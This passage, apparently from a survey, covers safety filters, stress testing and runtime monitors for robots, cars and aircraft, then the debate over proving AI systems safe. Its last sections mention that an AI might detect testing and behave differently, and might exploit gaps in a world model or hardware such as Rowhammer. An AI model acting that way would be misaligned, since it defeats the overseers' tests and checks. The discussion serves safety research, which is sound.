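One of them trains several prediction networks and uses disagreement between them as a warning. None of the networks had been trained on data from the patch, and they all made the same wrong prediction. The other is Huriot and colleagues' adaptive filter, whose score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch because the learned value and the target were wrong in the same direction.

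Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the network infers from the next camera image. The difference between the two rose sharply when the car reached the patch. The filter then searched a wider region around each prediction for the state with the lowest safety value, and steered the car away in time.

The filter was also tested by replaying recorded commands on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, the filter rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best rival filter.

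Their theorem is much weaker than these results. It combines adaptive conformal inference with a calibration on whole trajectories. For the settings used on the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the search radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps. It also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that filtering can violate this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery maneuvers. The filter also reacts only to errors that have already occurred, much as the friction estimators could respond only after a slip.

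### Keeping a bank of candidate models

The eight models in the cruise-control study are a small example of a *bank*, a finite list of candidate dynamics that a filter uses. A filter that has to satisfy every candidate in a large bank can be very cautious. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks the candidates by how well they predicted the last few steps, keeps those whose error is within a tolerance of the lowest error, and requires the barrier condition to hold for each one it keeps.

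The true parameters don't have to be in the bank. The proof requires three main things at every step:

- the bank contains a candidate that is no more optimistic about the barrier than the real machine is, whatever the command;
- that candidate is among those the filter keeps;
- some command satisfies the condition for all of the kept candidates.

Suppose the wall robot's bank contains drifts of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, and the true drift is 0.13. With α = 1 per second, a filter that keeps only the best-fitting candidate, 0.1, lets the robot go 3 cm over the line. If the filter also keeps 0.2, the robot stops 7 cm short of it. If the true drift is 0.25, every candidate is too low, and the robot ends up at least 5 cm over the line no matter which ones the filter keeps.

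A good fit to recent data doesn't make a candidate safe. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a large enough tolerance will always retain a suitable candidate if the bank has one, but the controller can't compute how large it must be. Only a tolerance large enough to keep every candidate in the bank is certain to work. They chose their tolerance by experiment.

In simulation, a drone carrying an unknown payload had to descend between obstacles while the wind reversed three times. None of the 11,341 models in the bank exactly matched the true wind, drag and payload. With this bank, the drone reached its goal safely from all 26 random starts. Three other filters, which adapt a continuous estimate, succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. A worst-case filter was safe in every run, but only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return.

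The conditions favored the bank because it covered winds up to 4.7 times as strong as the real one and included the payload as a parameter. The three competing adaptive methods modeled only an extra force. The drone also succeeded from every start when the filter used only the best-fitting model. The proof applies to those flights only if that model was also conservative enough at every step, which can't be determined from prediction error. A wider tolerance, however, increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

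On a real drone flying past an obstacle in the wind from a fan, the filter with the bank of models kept the drone out of the forbidden region in all eight flights. With one fixed model, the drone entered that region in six of eight flights.

### Gaussian processes and the smoothness bound

A *Gaussian process* fits a curve to data and attaches an uncertainty σ to every point, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, use one to learn a machine's dynamics during operation. Their filter subtracts a margin proportional to β·σ from the predicted dh/dt, where

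β = B + a term that depends on the noise and the amount of data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within β·σ of the prediction at every state and for every amount of data. Unlike conformal prediction, this bound doesn't require the controller to visit the same states as before. If a command exists that satisfies the condition everywhere, the machine is safe with the same probability.

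The guarantee requires the designer to know in advance a constant B, a limit on the *RKHS norm* of the part of the dynamics that the prior model misses. This norm measures how large and how jagged a function is, on a scale set by the *kernel*, the formula that relates values at neighboring points. The data may not reveal that B is too small, because for a given kernel, σ depends on where the measurements are taken but not on the measured values. If the true function has a deep, narrow dip between two measurements, σ there is the same as it would be without the dip.

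In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) study SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on the real machine and try only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. They argue that engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they know about a machine, and they report that an invalid B led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had also replaced the valid β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2.

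*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measures how often that shortcut fails. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, so B alone would make β at least 10 in the formula above. For each function, they drew 10,000 noisy data sets and set β to 2. On average, the true function left the predicted band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The kernel was correct and the noise was Gaussian in these tests, so the only error was in β.

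*PACSBO* (2024) points out that a very large B makes the algorithm too cautious to explore, and estimates the norm from data instead. The norm of the fitted curve tends to be too low an estimate, because the fit is usually smoother than the true function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) therefore deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

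Fiedler and colleagues avoid B. Their algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose which setting to try next. It relies for safety on a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly performance can change with the setting. An engineer may be able to get this constant from physics or a detailed simulation, but can't estimate it on the machine itself, because that would mean trying settings before knowing whether they are safe.

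## Finding the wrong assumption before and during operation

A proof does not reveal when a number or model the designer supplied is wrong, so engineers have to look for the error by testing the machine before it goes into service and comparing its behavior with the model while it runs.

Checking before operation and checking during operation both require a list of assumptions, like the one for the wall robot. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) also lists component failures separately, because a sensor that stops working is a different problem from a working sensor with noisy readings. If nobody has written an assumption down, the tests below will probably not cover it.

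### Sweeps

The simplest test is a *one-parameter sweep*. The engineer runs the complete system, usually in simulation, and moves one quantity away from its assumed value in steps while keeping everything else as modeled. The result is a margin, the largest error at which the system stays safe.

A sweep like this misses errors that are dangerous only in combination, such as the wall robot's 20% stronger motor and 0.9-second hold. If the motor is k times as strong as assumed, the robot holds each command for T seconds and α is 1 per second, then each command covers k·T times the remaining gap. The robot goes through the wall if k·T is greater than 1. A sweep of the hold time with the motor as strong as assumed finds that holds of up to 1 second are safe. A sweep of the motor strength with a 0.1-second hold finds that the motor can safely be up to ten times as strong as assumed. Both of the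 robot's errors are within these limits, but together they make k·T 1.08, so it goes through the wall.

A *joint sweep* varies both quantities at once and maps the whole boundary, which in this case is the curve k·T = 1. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of quantities. At nine values each, two quantities make 81 combinations and six make 531,441. Running 30 trials of each of those 531,441 combinations would take about 16 million runs.

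If the controller itself uses the quantity, the engineer has to vary the assumed value and the true value independently. This is a *mismatch sweep*, like the grip test by Sahin and colleagues. An easy mistake is to have the simulator and the controller read the friction coefficient from the same settings file. Changing the file then changes both values, and the sweep shows only how the controller performs when it has the right value.

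Sweeps also tend to hold each value constant for a whole run, so they usually miss sequences such as a gust in the fifth second followed by a sharp turn in the sixth. There are too many sequences to list, since even two possible disturbances at each of 50 steps give about 10¹⁵.

### Searching for the worst case

*Falsification* uses an optimizer, instead of a list, to find disturbances that cause a violation. The engineer supplies a simulator, the range of allowed disturbances and a measure of how close a run came to a violation, such as the smallest gap to the wall. The optimizer keeps adjusting the disturbances to shrink that gap until it finds a violation or runs out of time. If it finds a violation, the engineer can replay and study the failing run.

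The most likely failure can be more useful to find than the worst one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out that in many settings some failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment. Their method therefore searches for the most likely failure. Suppose a wall robot has a margin for a drift of 0.1 m/s, and drifts of up to 0.5 m/s can occur, but larger drifts are less likely. Falsification would tend to return 0.5 m/s, while adaptive stress testing would return a drift just above 0.1 m/s, the most likely one that takes the robot over the line.

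The method trains a program to choose the disturbance at every step of the simulation. The program's score has three parts:

- every step adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
- a run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus;
- a run that ends without failure loses points according to how far it stayed from one.

The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure gets the highest possible score. The last part helps the program early on, when no run has failed yet, because it ranks the harmless runs by how close they came to failing.

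Lee and colleagues used this on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototypes came as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try another continuation.

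Near collisions occurred in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. These percentages are not failure rates, because the search steered the aircraft towards near collisions. In a separate evaluation of about six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in 1.7 of every 10,000, about 20% fewer than its predecessor, TCAS.

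The individual failures were more informative than the counts. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other one. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received instructions to keep the same vertical speed and closed in on each other. This happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Under the traffic model, one encounter of this kind was billions of times as likely as another failure, in which one aircraft had too little room between two others.

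Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it was designed to alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

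A search can find only failures that its simulator can produce. In these tests the sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed perfectly after five seconds, or after three for a follow-up instruction, so the search could not reveal what happens when a pilot takes eight seconds. When a search found nothing, as 82 of the two-aircraft searches did, either no failure was reachable from that starting situation or the search missed one. The likelihoods also depend on the traffic model. Lee and colleagues think sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

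### What a clean result is worth

Random trials have one advantage over a search, which is that they support a statement about the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of 30 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

After 30 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. For larger numbers of trials, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so 300 trials without a failure lower it to 1%, and about 30,000 lower it to 1 in 10,000. The later version of ACAS X would pass a test of 100 random encounters without a near collision 98% of the time.

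Even 30,000 trials may be far too few for robots that work near people. Liu (2024), in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, cites an argument that such robots need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸. Showing this by trials alone would take about 300 million trials without a failure, or 570 years at one per minute.

The limit also holds only for the conditions that the engineer sampled, in the proportions sampled. Suppose a test covers ten levels of friction with 30 clean trials each. Pooling all 300 trials gives a limit of 1% for the average failure rate over the ten levels. The rate could still be almost 10% at one level and zero at the others. The 1% limit would not apply to a machine that later spends all its time at that one level, and the test gives no limit for levels of friction it did not cover.

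### Breaking things on purpose

Some assumptions fail too rarely for random trials to be much use. In *fault injection*, the engineer makes them fail deliberately, following a list of faults and when each should occur. The test shows whether the protection detected the faults, how long it took, and what state the machine ended up in.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, tested a safety monitor on a small wheeled robot that drives straight towards an obstacle. The monitor checks every command from the ordinary controller, and a fallback stops the motors if a command is unsafe. They wrote a faulty controller that jumps to the top speed of 25 cm/s near the obstacle. On the real robot, the fallback took over at about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. In simulation, they also added small and large errors to the distance readings and made an obstacle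 move towards the robot. The monitor tolerated the small errors and raised an alarm for the large errors and the moving obstacle.

Fault injection misses any fault that is not on the list of faults to inject, and the timing of a fault matters as much as the fault itself. A protection that handles a command sticking 50 cm from an obstacle may fail if the command sticks at 6 cm. An adaptive search could choose when to inject faults as well as which ones to inject, but it would need many more runs.

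Before these tests, Bohrer and colleagues had to measure the robot to get the numbers for their model. At top speed it needed about 2.5 cm to stop. The distance sensor was off by up to 3 cm, depending on temperature and voltage, so the 2.6 cm gap in the test was about as large as the sensor's worst error. One control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because of slow sensor software, and they used 220 milliseconds in the model.

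Measurements like these describe one robot with one battery on one floor, and the largest delay in a sample may not be the largest that can occur. They also don't show how much error the whole system can tolerate. To find that out, an engineer has to increase the error until safety fails, preferably where failure does no harm, for example by using a line of tape instead of a wall. The friction tests on the full-size car stopped before that point.

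An engineer can also inject a fault into a proof. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving controller that never brakes but still passes verification. It passes because the model of the surroundings assumes that obstacles always move in ways that never require the car to brake. In a second kind of error, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the controller would have to act. At the extreme, they exclude all behavior, so the theorem is true of any controller.

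A quick check is to replace the controller with an absurd one and see whether the proof still succeeds. Selvaraj and colleagues offer a more systematic check, a set of conditions that link the assumptions to the invariant in the proof. If a model meets them, neither error can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe. The conditions don't show that the assumptions hold in real traffic.

### Deriving a monitor from the model

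An assumption that was true during testing can become false later, when the brakes wear or the floor gets wet. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, therefore settle for a narrower question than whether the model is right in general, namely whether it fits the present run. Their method derives a monitor from the verified model:

1. Write the controller's rules and the equations of motion as one program that repeats, and prove that every run of it is safe.
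2. Take two successive observations and ask whether some run of the program leads from the first to the second.
3. Have a theorem prover turn this question into a formula that contains only arithmetic on measured values.
4. During operation, insert the measurements into the formula in every control cycle.

If the formula is true in every cycle, the safety proof applies to the run so far. The older *Simplex* method also uses a monitor to switch from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to Platzer, ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the whole model instead of only the controller's decisions.

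For the small robot, let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the top speed and ε the longest control cycle. The monitor has two parts. The controller check accepts a new speed v if

v = 0, or d ≥ ε·V and 0 ≤ v ≤ V.

With the measured numbers, ε·V is 5.5 cm, so the robot may drive only if it can cover a full cycle at top speed without hitting anything. The plant check comes after the robot has moved for a time t. It requires that

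t ≤ ε and d ≥ v·(ε − t),

where d is the new distance. The robot must still have room to continue at the same speed until the end of the longest possible cycle.

The controller check catches a bad command before it reaches the motors, so the fallback starts from a state that the proof covers. The plant check catches bad motion after it has happened, when the physical assumptions have already failed, and Bohrer and colleagues promise only a best effort in that case. Mitsch and Platzer also describe a prediction monitor, which checks whether the machine will stay safe until the next cycle.

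The plant check is deliberately loose. A differential equation predicts one exact path, and real sensor readings always deviate from it a little, so an exact comparison would raise alarms constantly. Bohrer and colleagues therefore test only what the safety proof needs. As a result, the check can miss a dangerous fault, such as motors that run at twice the commanded speed and move the robot at 50 cm/s. If readings are 0.2 seconds apart and the robot starts 58 cm from the obstacle, the next readings are 48, 38, 28, 18 and 8 cm. All of them pass, because the check requires only 0.5 cm. At 8 cm the robot is still allowed to drive, and it hits the obstacle 0.16 seconds later, before the next reading.

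A stricter monitor could compare each reading with the predicted distance. After one cycle the robot is 5 cm closer than predicted. This is not yet evidence of a fault, because each reading can be off by up to 3 cm, and the errors in two readings can add up to 6 cm. After two cycles the discrepancy is 10 cm, and the monitor can stop the robot with 38 cm to spare. It would catch the strong motors in time, but it would also raise alarms over harmless deviations.

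### Alarms on a faster vehicle

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied the same tools to a harder case than a slow robot on a straight line. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, a simulated car follows lines and arcs between waypoints. The model treats the car as moving along ideal arcs, with a tolerance of 1 m around them, but the simulator's physics are more complicated. The table gives the average speed and the share of plant checks that failed.

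| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Large clover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth steering, slow | 6.3 m/s, 8% | 4.0 m/s, 4% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Smooth steering, fast | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Full left or full right | 4.3 m/s, 37% | 3.8 m/s, 19% | Did not finish |
| Amateur human | 9.9 m/s, 41% | 9.7 m/s, 21% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

On the first two tracks, the controller with smooth steering broke the model's assumptions more often when it drove faster. Bohrer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between compliance and performance. But speed isn't the only cause. The controller that steers only hard left or hard right was the slowest and had far more alarms, probably because its jerky motion looks less like an arc.

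The paper also reports that the formal guarantees applied most of the time, which is true on the first two tracks, but on the large clover the self-driving car's motion failed the check two times out of three. No safety violations occurred on any track, so most of these alarms did not signal an imminent accident. An engineer could reduce the number of alarms by allowing a deviation of more than 1 m, but the guarantee would then be weaker, because it would only keep the car within a wider band around the path.

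Both robot studies assume that sensors are accurate, or at least that their errors stay within a general tolerance. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the monitors to machines that can observe only part of their state.

### Widening the model until it fits

When a model raises too many alarms, an engineer can also change the model through *conformance testing*. The engineer records the real system's inputs and outputs, computes every output the model could have produced from the same inputs, and checks whether any measurements fall outside that set. If any do, the engineer enlarges the assumed range of disturbances or sensor errors until the model covers the recordings. For linear models, Liu shows that this check reduces to a linear inequality in the centers and sizes of the assumed error sets, which makes it much easier to find sets that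 fit the recordings.

One of Liu's examples is a mobile robot that must never be moving when it touches a pedestrian. Nobody can write equations for what a pedestrian will do, so the model only sets a fixed limit on how much people can accelerate in any direction. Liu and colleagues compared this model with videos of real pedestrians.

Suppose the robot assumes that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². One second after the robot measures a pedestrian's position and velocity, the pedestrian can be up to 1 m from where they would be at constant velocity. If one person in the recordings is 1.3 m away from that point after one second, the limit has to rise to at least 2.6 m/s². The robot must then allow for a deviation of 5.2 m after two seconds instead of 4 m, so it will stop for people more often.

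The recordings are only a sample, though. If everyone in them was walking, the model may not cover a child who starts to run. The zero-failure bound applies here too, but only to recordings that weren't used to widen the model, since the widened model covers the others by construction. Widening can also hide a fault. If a sensor was already failing when the engineer made the recordings, the new model will treat its readings as normal.

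Liu proposes running the same comparison during operation to catch behavior that the recordings missed. A measurement outside the set would trigger a fail-safe action.

### What the fallback takes for granted

ModelPlex and Liu's monitor both rely on a fallback, usually braking. The fallback only helps if further assumptions about the world hold: that there is time to act, that the actuators work, and that the machine can recover from its current state.

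Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect that the tires are slipping, during which the car covers 4 m. Including those 4 m, the car needs 26.7 m to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but 72 m if the coefficient is 0.3. If an engineer planned the fallback using the dry-road value, the stopping distance would be 45 m too short on the slippery road. The monitor would raise the alarm correctly, but the fallback would rely on the same false assumption about friction that led to the alarm.

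ACAS X is itself a fallback for when pilots and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart. Many of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found depended on ACAS X's weakest assumption, which is how long the pilot takes to respond. In the cruise-control tests by Zhou and colleagues, even maximum braking was not enough on hundreds of steps.

A fallback can also make things worse. In UCSD PL's *Model meets reality* (2015), programmers describe spending months proving that their monitor would keep a quadcopter inside a rectangular box. Their model had no wind. When wind pushed the real quadcopter out of the box, the monitor blocked every pilot command that would have brought it back. This was consistent with their theorems, which didn't cover a quadcopter outside the box.

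They considered requiring the quadcopter's distance from the box to shrink exponentially whenever it was outside, but had not yet tested this. A control barrier function already has such a property, because its condition forces h to rise whenever h is negative. Even then, a steady wind can hold the quadcopter a fixed distance outside the box, as the drift did with the wall robot.

Mitsch and Platzer state that no fallback can be proved safe unless there is a bound on how far the real system can depart from the model.

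### Why the regress doesn't make monitoring useless

If the fallback needs assumptions, a second monitor could check them, but its fallback would need assumptions too, so no chain of monitors can provide certainty about the physical world. Even the software depends on parts that haven't been proved correct. Bohrer and colleagues list what an engineer must trust in VeriPhy: about 12,000 lines of theorem-prover code, a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solver, and a barrier in memory between the untrusted controller and the monitor.

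But the fallback's assumptions can be much simpler than the ones they replace. For example, it may assume that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² of deceleration, rather than that a neural network drives safely in traffic. A mechanic can test the brakes in an afternoon, but not the network's driving, and the assumption about the brakes stays the same when someone retrains the controller.

The benefit of a fallback also depends on whether it fails together with the controller. Suppose the controller's ordinary assumptions fail on one trip in 1,000, and the fallback fails once in every 1,000 times that the machine needs it. If the failures are independent, both occur on one trip in a million. If one in 20 of the events that make the controller fail also disables the fallback, as ice might, both fail on roughly one trip in 20,000. That is about 20 times less often than with no fallback, but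 50 times more often than if the failures were independent.

The relevant number is how often the fallback fails when the ordinary assumptions are already false. Braking tests on a dry track don't measure this. An engineer has to inject a fault and then trigger the fallback. By the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 such activations without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for the kinds of faults tested.

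### Assumptions that no monitor can check in time

Some errors do not show up in the data a monitor uses. For example, the wall robot's position sensor reads 0.4 m short. If a monitor checks the change between successive readings against the model, this constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. The reported position changes at exactly the commanded speed, so every check passes while the robot crosses the line. Only a second source of information, such as a switch on the wall or another sensor with different weaknesses, could reveal the error.

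A monitor also can't detect whether the designer chose the right goal. In Bohrer and colleagues' study, the simulated car counts as safe if it follows its waypoints and obeys the speed limits. If someone places a waypoint inside a wall, the car can drive into the wall while still complying with the model.

Other errors become visible too late. Monitors work with samples, and Mitsch and Platzer note that without a limit on how far the system can deviate, monitors detect a departure only at the sampling points. A tire's friction limit, for example, may first become apparent during an emergency stop.

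Sudden actions by others are harder still. In some of the ACAS X encounters, two aircraft were about to pass each other in level flight when one of them dived or climbed into the other's path. Nothing in the earlier data distinguished this from a normal pass, and once the maneuver began, the pilots had too little time to respond. The designers could make ACAS X intervene before such passes, but pilots would then get more alerts in encounters that were never dangerous. The designers have to estimate in advance how likely the maneuver is and build that estimate into the system.

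## Whether proofs can cover AI systems acting in the world

A few numbers describe the state of a quadcopter in a box or a car on a track. An AI system that writes software, advises patients or orders DNA from a laboratory affects computers, markets and human bodies, and nobody has equations for these as short as the wall robot's. Some researchers nevertheless propose to prove such systems safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

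- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit.

These parts correspond roughly to the equations, the safe set and the certificate in control engineering. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs. For example, it could prove that a program never recommends more than 50 mg of a drug, but not that 50 mg won't harm the patient, because that depends on the patient's body.

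Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence for dangerous systems. Testers may miss a serious flaw, and an AI might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

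Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof that they obey the rules. Such a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, and they cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. People could therefore use a design from an AI they don't trust, as long as its proof passes the check.

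Their argument that only proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every world that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This inference holds for a fully described computer with finitely many states. For a machine that interacts with its surroundings, the lack of a proof means only that a violation exists in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one.

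Suppose the axioms allow the wall robot to drift at up to 0.2 m/s, and its filter has a margin of 0.1 m/s. Safety can't be proved, because a drift of 0.15 m/s would take the robot over the line. But if the real drift is 0.05 m/s, the robot never crosses it.

### Where the world model comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it.

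| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
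| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction may leave out detail, but it includes every behavior the underlying laws allow. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt this will work for the economy or for human users, so they suggest that AI systems write the models as readable programs, or learn a range of theories from data. To cover people, the model could specify a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting one, much as Liu's robot did with pedestrians.

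Progress on the higher levels has been slow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a formal model as they learn, and cites work in which researchers could measure the abstraction's error. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) says that a model that predicts well isn't enough, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

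The obvious worry is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and someone has to justify that number with evidence from outside the proof.

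They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict their effects, so accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weak because the AI might need to know about only one weakness in our defenses, whereas a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in its neural network, where no one can audit it.

Their third answer is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only proofs have this problem, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

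### Known laws and unknown bodies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both papers, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules that a prover could use. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

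Biology is much harder. To prove that a new virus is harmless, Dickson says, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

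Omohundro replied that physicists do know the basic laws for everyday matter. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Others in the discussion objected that physicists can know the laws without being able to calculate with them. Physicists choose their approximations for each problem, often using experiments, and nobody has worked out from the basic laws alone how water freezes.

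The critics are right on this point, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of it in a footnote. They write that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone.

Omohundro's other replies are stronger. A proof doesn't always need a simulation. A weight on a frictionless spring, for example, keeps its total energy. If the spring's stiffness is 100 N/m and the energy is 0.5 joules, the weight can never be more than 10 cm from its resting point, however long it swings. Barrier functions also put limits on a system's behavior without simulating it. Such shortcuts are unlikely to exist for an arbitrary system, but engineers can choose designs that have them. For instance, if nobody can predict how long a search program will run, engineers can add a time limit and a safe default.

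Omohundro suggests an easier specification, in which a DNA synthesizer makes only sequences that an official body has approved with a digital signature. The proof then has to cover cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware instead of the human body. This is much more feasible, but it promises much less than the 2023 paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro imagined AI systems that produce only designs "provably safe for humans". If the official body signs a harmful sequence by mistake, the synthesizer will still make it.

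So for now, Dickson's argument rules out guarantees that depend on a detailed model of a human body. It has little force against the signature-checking synthesizer, but many uses of AI don't allow such a narrow specification. Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. The world model would have to include the code of every server the program might contact, and the specification would have to describe harms that no one has discovered yet.

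### How accurate the model has to be

Omohundro says the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary. A rough model may be good enough against an ordinary person, but a powerful AI will look for the places where the model is wrong.

The Rowhammer attack shows how a proof's assumptions about hardware can fail. A computer's digital model treats memory cells as independent, but in real chips, repeatedly reading some cells can flip bits in their neighbors. Attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys. A proof about the software assumes that memory doesn't change by itself. Omohundro concludes that the proofs must extend down to the electronics.

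This makes the proposal harder to carry out in the very cases where its supporters say it is needed. Ordinary engineering models work partly because no adversary is trying to break them. Omohundro points out that engineers build reliable bridges from tables and approximate equations, and that a proof checker could confirm that a design follows the rules. But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. One critic replied that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still build in a fault. An AI that searches for designs could find such faults without ill intent if it optimizes for something the rules don't cover.

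A proof also has to be about the right machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the circuits in a delivered synthesizer match those in its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper sensors that erase the cryptographic keys if someone opens the device. The sensors would help, but they need their own physical model, and Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

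### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. The time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

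Jobst Heitzig, a researcher more sympathetic to the programme, had a similar doubt. Omohundro (2024) invited questions in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, and Heitzig replied that all models are somewhat wrong, so it is unclear what a guarantee about a model actually guarantees.

Control engineers have a partial answer. They can prove a safety guarantee for a range of models, then test the narrower question of whether the real system falls within that range. With Gurriet's Segway filter, for example, an engineer knew to check the vehicle's weight. This approach is worthwhile if the narrower question is easier to test than the original one, as it is here, since weighing a Segway is easier than testing every way it might move.

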